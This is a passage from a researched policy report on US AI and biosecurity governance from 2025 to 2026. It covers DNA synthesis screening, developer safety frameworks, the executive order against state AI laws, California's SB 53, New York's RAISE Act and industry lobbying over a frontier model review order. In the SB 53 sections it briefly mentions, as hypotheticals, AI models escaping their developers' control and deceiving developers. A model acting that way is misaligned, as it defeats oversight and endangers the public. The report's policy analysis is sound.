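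The revocation in January 2025 did not cancel the framework. On May 5, 2025, in a separate order on the safety of biological research, Executive Order 14292, Trump gave OSTP 90 days, until August 3, to revise or replace it. The new version was supposed to take a "commonsense approach" and encourage screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". OSTP had used the same three adjectives in its description of Biden's framework.

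OSTP missed the deadline by fifteen months. In the meantime, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page for researchers run by the health department's emergency preparedness office, said that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that the new one would appear there. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote in a June 2026 letter that more than 400 days had passed since Trump's order, and asked whether a new framework existed. In July the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether one did.

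It is unclear how far the old funding condition applied during this period. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* says the May 2025 order "countermanded" it. Some suppliers kept their public assurances. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* attests that the company follows the 2024 framework, and Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening* describes the industry's screening guidelines as compliant with Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order. Both pages are undated, so they may simply be out of date. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* program still had a current page in August 2026, so work inside the government had not stopped.

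The White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, compares it with the earlier version.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
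| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST verifies the screening tools and tries to defeat them |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop machines | Conditions on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |

Suppliers will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, four years after Biden signed the 2023 order.

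The policy has the same large gap as the framework. A private company or individual that takes no federal research money may buy from a supplier that screens nothing. The president can attach conditions to research grants under existing law, but covering everyone else would take an act of Congress. Trump's successor can also revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding. The policy also places no new duties on AI developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that responsibility falls on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the companies that build the models or design tools.

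The screening measure survived when the reporting requirement did not. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes this to a rare combination of support from both parties on national security grounds, industry backing for binding rules, and several biosecurity incidents. Trump's AI Action Plan endorsed screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill by Tom Cotton, a conservative Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require screening by every supplier selling to American customers. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, former White House officials, AI companies and some members of the suppliers' own trade group signed an open letter asking Congress for such a law (GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

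The suppliers' support makes sense because screening costs money, and a company that already does it loses business to competitors that don't. A rule for everyone removes that disadvantage. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of presidential power, describes this process more generally. In the model, a president's action lasts if it strengthens the groups that favor it and so weakens later opposition. The 2024 framework may have worked this way by rewarding suppliers that screened, though most of the large ones had been screening for years. The reporting requirement for AI developers created no such group, because filing reports didn't gain a developer any customers.

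Some screening policy would probably have existed without the 2023 order, given the 2010 guidance. Biden tied it to research money, and Trump's officials kept that idea and added inspection and penalties. But for a year and a half, neither researchers nor members of Congress could be sure what the rules were.

### AI developers before and after

The 2023 order required developers to report confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it did not require them to publish anything or let outsiders test their models. If the safety practices that companies adopted publicly depended on the order, they did so indirectly, because companies expected stricter rules or wanted to please the White House.

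Those practices were uneven well before the revocation. In mid-2024, when the order had been in force for about nine months, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described patchy compliance with the safety pledges that companies had made a year earlier. OpenAI had reportedly squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. Grant Fergusson, of the advocacy group EPIC, complained that outsiders couldn't see what companies' red-teaming was looking for or what it found.

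Most leading developers publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A model report, often called a system card or model card, gives test results for one model.

| Developer | First safety framework | Report on a 2024 model | Report on a 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Claude 3: on release day | Claude Opus 4: on release day |
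| OpenAI | December 2023 | GPT-4o: about 12 weeks after release | GPT-4.1: none at release |
| Google | May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: on the day of its announcement | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about three weeks after first release |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Grok-2: none | Grok 4: about six weeks after release |

Safety frameworks became more common after the revocation. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones within weeks, in February 2025. If companies had been writing frameworks to satisfy the 2023 order, Meta would have had no reason to finish one just after Trump revoked it. Some commitments became looser, however. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework.

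Reports on individual models got worse at Google, stayed punctual at Anthropic and improved slightly at xAI, which went from publishing none to publishing them late. OpenAI's record was mixed in both periods. It published reports on release day for o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Two days before o3, it released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Its longest delay in the table, for GPT-4o, came while the 2023 order was in force, so OpenAI's inconsistent reporting began before the revocation.

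Outside testing changed least. Anthropic and OpenAI kept giving government testers access to new models. Private groups also kept testing models. Apollo Research, for example, examined o1 in 2024 and an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. METR, another of these groups, had already warned in Transformer's article that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely.

### Other reasons for what developers did

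The February frameworks resulted from a promise that sixteen AI companies made to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon met that deadline, and xAI published its draft at the same time. The Seoul promise was as voluntary as the commitments the White House had obtained, but it had a deadline and an international audience, and the revocation did not affect it.

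European law matters more for the second half of 2025. From August 2, the European Union's AI Act required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Act's code of practice, while Meta refused. California's legislature was also working on a bill to require published frameworks and reports, and Governor Newsom signed it in September. A company that expected to need these documents within months had little to gain by abandoning them in January. Between the revocation and the start of the European duties, when developers were under the least legal pressure, Google and xAI released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 without reports. The Grok 4 report came out later in August, after the duties began. This timing is consistent with the revocation having had an effect, but it covers only a few releases.

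Competition could have produced the same delays. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, and R1's low price and strong results pushed American developers to release new models faster. Commercial motives can also promote safety, because business customers want evidence that a model is reliable before they build on it. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, published its reports on time in both periods.

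Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the 2023 order, so developers knew before January 20 that it might happen. A company that wanted to relax its safety practices could have begun planning in November 2024, or earlier if it expected him to win. The order also applied to every large American developer, so there is no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. Chinese developers were never subject to it, but they differ from American ones in too many other ways to be a good comparison.

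Developers continued most of their public safety work after the 2023 order was revoked, and expanded some of it, which is enough evidence to conclude that the order wasn't what sustained that work. But this evidence doesn't show whether the order had any effect. Biden's officials may have helped make frameworks and outside tests normal, and companies may continue these practices after the original pressure is gone.

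It is also unknown whether any developer let its security slip once it no longer had to describe it to Commerce.

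## The order against state AI laws, and what binding state law did

California's frontier AI law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is one likely reason developers kept publishing safety documents after Trump revoked the 2023 order. The Trump administration has wanted to stop such state laws since before California passed this one, but Congress refused to suspend them in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an order telling agencies to challenge them in court, withhold broadband money from states that have them, and argue that federal law overrides them. The agencies missed most of his deadlines, and California's law took effect on schedule, three weeks after he signed the December order.

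### The moratorium that failed in the Senate

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Microsoft and Meta wanted the ban, as did Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The procedure senators were using excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget, so they rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a June version that tied the ten-year ban to $500 million in new broadband funding.

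Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy. The Markup (2025) reported that the few Republican senators who broke with their party worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. Maria Cantwell called that version "just another giveaway to tech companies", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

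Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once his compromise collapsed. Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill that autumn, but gave up in early December. Trump signed his order on December 11.

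### Why the order could not do the same thing

An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so Trump's December order, Executive Order 14365, relies on agencies and Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls on the administration to work with Congress on a national standard and, until one exists, to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" of the states.

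Congress can preempt, or override, state law by saying so in a statute. A court can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal statute, or because Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left the states no room. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by rule, but only within the authority Congress gave it. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety, so a state law on the subject has very little federal law to conflict with.

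The failed moratorium weakens the president's position. In the steel seizure case, Congress's earlier rejection of the method Truman used counted against him. A state could make a similar argument about AI, particularly over the broadband money, because the Senate considered a funding condition and dropped it. The parallel is imperfect because the Senate only removed language from a bill, and Congress did not forbid anything.

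| Task in the order | Legal basis | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | The Constitution's commerce clause, existing federal regulations, or other grounds | Jan 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9; the department backed xAI in two lawsuits |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | The statute on Commerce's telecommunications agency | Mar 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24 |
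| Conditions on broadband money | The statute that created the broadband program | Mar 11, 2026 | States were still waiting for full guidance on September 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Mar 11, 2026 | Proposed in July |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a disclosure standard | None named | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until Commerce publishes its list |
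| Recommendation to Congress | The president's right to propose laws | None | Published on March 20 |

### The litigation task force

The Justice Department met its deadline a day early with a memo, which it pointed out to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The task force's only job under the order was to challenge state AI laws. The order suggested several grounds, including that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts have long read the Constitution as limiting state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily.

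That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects outside the state. An AI developer based in California would have an even weaker complaint about a California law.

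The department has supported two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the department joined the case on April 24, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. Colorado was already rewriting the law. The replacement passed the state House 57–6 on May 9, and its rules take effect in January 2027, PPC Land reported.

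The other lawsuit concerns a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic images of people's intimate parts. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department backed xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It filed a statement of interest, which is a way for the federal government to weigh in on a case (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*).

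On September 4 the judge refused to block the ban while the case continued. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor. AI Challenge Watch's page on the lawsuit, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, shows that he relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case. The ruling kept the state law in force without deciding how far states may regulate AI. xAI appealed the same day.

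Section 8 of the order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI only from the recommendation to Congress. Nothing in section 3 stops the task force from suing over those laws. Some summaries of the order, including Secure Privacy's, are therefore too broad when they say that it leaves state child safety laws alone.

Neither of these lawsuits is about a frontier safety law.

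### The list and the broadband money

Commerce had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, naming "onerous" ones and those the task force should consider challenging. It had to identify at least the laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had not published the evaluation, more than six weeks after it was due. Without it, states could not tell which of their laws put funding at risk.

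The money comes from a 2021 program called Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The administration changed the rules in 2025 to favor cheaper projects, which left about $21 billion left over. That averages about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories, though the real shares vary widely. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

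It is unclear how much federal law allows. The program's statute lets Commerce approve other uses of the money that serve the program's goals, but it does not mention state AI laws. Trump seems to have anticipated the objection, because he told Commerce to explain how a "fragmented" set of AI laws threatens broadband projects. The government would have to persuade a judge that, for example, a California rule on reporting AI accidents makes it harder to lay cable. In a similar dispute, a federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from attaching immigration enforcement conditions to public safety grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*.

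Commerce has not put the condition to that test. In March its telecommunications agency, NTIA, postponed the guidance to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised the guidance for "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). On September 3 the agency released some of the money for new construction (Neenan, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). A day later it said that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting on September 30, when senators pressed the agency about it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

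The AI condition only partly explains the delay, since the agency was also deciding what states could buy with the money. In February, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told senators that states would keep the money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, which still found it unclear how Commerce would enforce Trump's threat. Cutting off the funds would also hurt some of the president's own supporters, because the money goes largely to rural areas, many of which elect Republicans.

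Trump also told every agency to consider attaching a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

### The two commissions

The 2023 order had left out independent agencies, but Trump's order directly addresses the chairmen of two of them. It tells the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He has 90 days to do so, starting when the Commerce Department identifies the state laws it considers onerous. Trump's order cites no statute for this. Congress wrote the commission's main statute for telephones, radio and television, so a developer or a state could argue that it doesn't cover AI models.

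The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got further. Its policy statement was due on March 11, and in April a spokesman told Axios it would come out "very soon". The FTC voted 2–0 to publish a proposed version, which appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and took comments until July 31. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. In its proposal, the FTC argues that AI companies have led customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly trains its model to pursue an ideological goal deceives them. Suppose a state makes a developer liable when employers who use its model hire fewer people from a protected group. The developer might adjust the model's answers to avoid being sued. If it does not tell users, the FTC could treat the adjustment as deception, even if the developer was obeying state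 law. The FTC concludes that federal law would override the state law to the extent that the two conflict.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal lets a company avoid liability by prominently telling users what its model aims to do. A developer could then make the adjustment, disclose it, and comply with both laws. But Arnold & Porter thought the FTC might answer that a state law can still be an obstacle to the federal one if it pushes companies to make changes they cannot easily explain.

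EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that the proposed statement exceeded the agency's authority and could not preempt laws that Congress had left alone. EPIC (2026) similarly argued that the federal government can preempt state AI laws only through legislation. Both are right that the statement would not settle the matter, because it would set out how the FTC reads its statute, and since *Loper Bright* a judge does not have to accept that reading.

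While the FTC was working, Colorado repealed and replaced the law that Trump's order had named as its leading example, as Tech Policy Press points out. The FTC says the new version raises similar concerns.

### Whether the order deterred states anyway

A threat can change state law without a lawsuit, because a legislator who hears that a bill might cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars may narrow or drop it. Such decisions leave little evidence. Axios reported that the White House was calling state legislators and intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. In early 2026, a Republican legislator in Utah proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The White House told the state's senators that it categorically opposed the bill, and the bill did not pass.

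States as a whole kept pursuing AI laws after the order. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures cited in *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (The News International, 2026). New York's governor signed a frontier AI law about a week after the order, and Illinois passed one in 2026. State bills did become narrower, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) links this to earlier failures, when governors vetoed or derailed broad bills they thought too hard on the industry. Colorado's delay also came before the order, as the state postponed its law in August 2025, months before Trump signed.

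The White House probably has the most influence over Republican legislators, but Democratic states have passed the frontier AI laws. Stopping a bill in Utah does little for a developer that also does business in California, because it still has to comply with California's law. To free developers from these laws, the administration would have to defeat them in California, New York and Illinois.

### What California and New York require

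California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, protects its unreleased models from theft, and manages the dangers of models it uses only internally. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape their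 developers' control. If the company makes a significant change to its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report serious dangers.

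New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators passed a stricter version in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that they rewrite it to resemble SB 53.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
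| Main targets | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Public safety framework | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

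The state attorney general enforces the penalties under both laws. Neither law requires a license or government approval before release, so a developer can still release a dangerous model if its own framework allows it. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue, but it is a hundred times the maximum fine for refusing to answer questions under the Defense Production Act.

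### Evidence that developers comply

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53, and xAI dated its new one December 31, the day before the law took effect. The timing is good evidence that the law prompted these documents, but weaker evidence that it made the companies safer, because both already had frameworks and the European Union required much of the same content. SB 53 added a penalty for a company that ignores its own framework.

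In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the protections against misbehavior that OpenAI's own framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

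Under SB 53, this was an allegation that OpenAI had broken the law, whereas under a voluntary framework it would have been an argument about the company's reputation. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the state was taking the allegation seriously. The case also showed that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing vaguely, because the law lets it write the framework it must follow.

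Incident reports are harder to assess. SB 53 keeps them out of public records, and the first anonymized summary from the Office of Emergency Services is due on January 1, 2027. Even then, a low number may not mean that few dangerous events occurred, because the law defines incidents narrowly and near misses may go unreported. A model that escapes its developer's control counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if it deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

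Developers' public frameworks still follow these state laws, and the similar European rules, more closely than any federal order, partly because no president has ordered companies to publish a framework. The 2023 order required developers to submit confidential reports, which BIS collected once. SB 53 has done more, with a modest fine and a continuing duty that Trump cannot revoke. California's emergency office can accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, but the federal government has not yet produced one.

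### The case for one national standard

In his order, Trump argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", and that some states regulate beyond their borders. A frontier model is the same product in Ohio as in California, so one set of rules makes sense. Voters in Ohio also have no say in what California requires. A federal regulator would have access that no state has to classified intelligence about how foreign hackers or weapons programs might use a model, and it could negotiate with other governments.

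The argument about start-ups is weak when applied to frontier laws. A company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53, and few start-ups can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The frontier laws also differ little, since New York deliberately copied much of California's approach. A developer can meet both states' reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The complaint is stronger against laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which vary more and can affect small companies.

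SB 53 may be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could likewise argue that SB 53 forces it to give opinions about the dangers of its product. California would answer that the required disclosures concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the state has long required companies to disclose hazards.

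The hardest question is what to do about state laws before a national standard exists. Supporters of preemption fear that states will pass so many laws that a later federal statute cannot sort them out. Opponents fear that Congress will remove the state laws and then fail to replace them, as could have happened under the 2025 moratorium. A bill can avoid both problems by imposing federal duties at the same time as it suspends state ones, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes one such attempt. The December 2025 order is riskier because it tells agencies to act against state laws while the national standard is only a recommendation to Congress.

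## Industry pressure on orders and rules

In his December 2025 order, Trump sided with companies that wanted fewer state AI laws. Companies have also tried to weaken or stop federal measures aimed at them, with some success. In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned a finished rule on AI chip exports that Nvidia had attacked the day it came out. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models a few hours before the ceremony, after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, reportedly phoned to object. Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later.

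### Where companies can step in

An order is easiest to change while officials are drafting it. The White House does not have to publish a draft or take comments, so it chooses which companies to consult. The public usually learns what those companies asked for only through leaks. Once officials have settled the text, a company that still objects has to reach the president, or someone he listens to, before he signs.

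After a president signs an order, companies try to influence the agencies that carry it out. They can comment on a proposed rule, as they did on the 2024 reporting proposal, or press an agency's leaders to delay it until the next election. They can also sue once an agency acts against them, and the prospect of a lawsuit can lead an agency to require less.

Elections take longer, but they can undo more. A new president can revoke an order in a day, and a new Congress can replace it with a lighter law, so companies have reason to spend on both presidential and congressional campaigns.

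The best-documented dispute so far was over a voluntary order, even though companies can ignore a voluntary scheme and so should have little reason to fight one.

### The order due on May 21, 2026

The order was a response to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners because it was so good at finding software flaws. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who would test models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system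 like the one for new drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. The draft they settled on asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to some models for up to 90 days.

Most of what is known about the next few days comes from anonymous sources. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) was the first detailed account, published in Politico on the evening of the cancellation. *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report, added the arguments on each side. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gave the timing of the invitations and the cancellation. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* covered the order's revival in June.

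| When | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Early that week | Officials brief Sacks, who says he can live with the order but wants a shorter review | *Silicon override*, unnamed source |
| Tuesday, May 19 | The White House describes the order to companies | Cai and colleagues, unnamed sources |
| Wednesday, May 20 | The White House invites the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon | Frazier and Rozenshtein |
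| Wednesday night | Sacks raises the fear that voluntary review will become mandatory | Cai and colleagues, unnamed official |
| Thursday morning | Sacks calls Trump without telling White House staff | Cai and colleagues, unnamed official |
| Thursday, about three hours before the ceremony | The White House cancels, with some executives already on planes | Frazier and Rozenshtein |
| Thursday afternoon | Trump talks to executives including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, then tells his staff the order cannot go forward | *Silicon override*, unnamed source |
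| Monday, June 1 | After a meeting that Sacks joins by phone, Trump approves a 30-day version | WIRED, unnamed officials |
| Tuesday, June 2 | Aides finish the text in the morning and Trump signs it without a ceremony | WIRED and O'Brien |

Trump told reporters on Thursday, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He added that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* also quotes him as saying that the order "could have been a blocker" to an industry that was creating jobs. He did not say which aspects he disliked, and he did not mention Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg in these remarks.

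Sources disagree about whether Musk and Zuckerberg influenced the decision. Semafor credited both men, along with Sacks, with persuading the White House to drop the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* put all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, early enough to have influenced the decision. But *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk wrote on X that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Both had reason to deny influencing Trump, but their version fits the Washington Post's timeline, in which the calls came after he had announced the postponement. Musk and Zuckerberg may only have reinforced a decision Trump had already made. The evidence that Sacks influenced it is much stronger.

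### What changed between the two texts

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. The signed text from the White House differs from it in two substantive ways. It cuts the government's period of access from "up to 90 days" to "up to 30 days", and it adds the commerce secretary to the list of officials to be consulted, where the draft had named only the director of NIST, who works for him. The other edits are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government".

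News reports made the revision sound larger than it was. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the May version as stricter. A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, and that Sacks had also secured a voluntary framework limited to advanced models. Both provisions were already in the May draft, and the licensing clause has the same wording in both versions. Sacks may well have won those points, but he must have done so before the postponement.

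In both texts, the period ends when a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners". O'Brien and WIRED say it ends at public release, which could come weeks or months later.

Industry officials had asked for 14 days, according to Cai and colleagues, so the cut from 90 days to 30 gave them most of what they wanted. The postponement also moved the deadline for designing the review scheme from July 20 to August 1. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the tech industry. He thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, because Trump signed practically the same document.

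### A divided industry

The industry did not have one position. OpenAI supported the outlines of the order before May 21, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Kahn reported that Anthropic had also indicated support. After the signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". Google also called it an important step, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in a statement that appears in *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* (Clark, 2026).

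Companies pushed Trump both to sign an order and to wait. Their statements from May are better evidence of their views than those from June, because companies have reason to praise an order once the president has signed it. In May, some wanted an order but disliked how far ahead it would make them share models. Several AI executives told WIRED for *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* that their companies might not be ready to share them 90 days ahead. After the cancellation, executives at several of the largest firms told the administration that it could not put off an order forever.

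Politicians and voters on Trump's side also wanted more oversight. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to him that week asking for testing and approval of powerful models before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79 percent favored government testing, and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules and published the poll the day after the cancellation, but the majorities were large.

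Smith argued in July that Washington had done both too much and too little. "The government doesn't have the tools it needs," he told Fortune (2026), and he asked for light-touch regulation with clear rules.

### The objections to a 90-day review

Delay was the most concrete complaint. Sacks told Fox Business that American developers were only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If that is right, a 90-day wait would use up between a third and a half of the lead, and a 30-day wait between a ninth and a sixth. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, so reviews would have overlapped, and it was unclear whether government testers could keep up. White House officials answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait.

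Sacks also argued that a voluntary review could become a license in practice, and that a later administration might abuse it. Officials replied that the order would not bind a future president anyway. This was legally correct, but a president who wanted compulsory review would find it easier to build on an office that already had staff, tests and a list of models. That June, the administration used other powers to hold back Anthropic and OpenAI models, which suggests that Sacks was right to worry about informal licensing, but that stopping this order would not prevent it as he expected. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process the government would make its demands through back channels.

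Others objected to how much discretion the order gave officials. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test, and the government helps choose which companies get early access. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the order overall but told O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" this power against a company they were fighting with, such as Anthropic. Shortening the review to 30 days did not reduce that power. A tech industry source also asked Axios why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws when other agencies had the expertise.

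Sacks said on his podcast that government approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. That was true of Anthropic in May 2026, but the next company to build such a model might not withhold it, and Anthropic might release its own if a competitor did so first.

### The rule on chips and model weights

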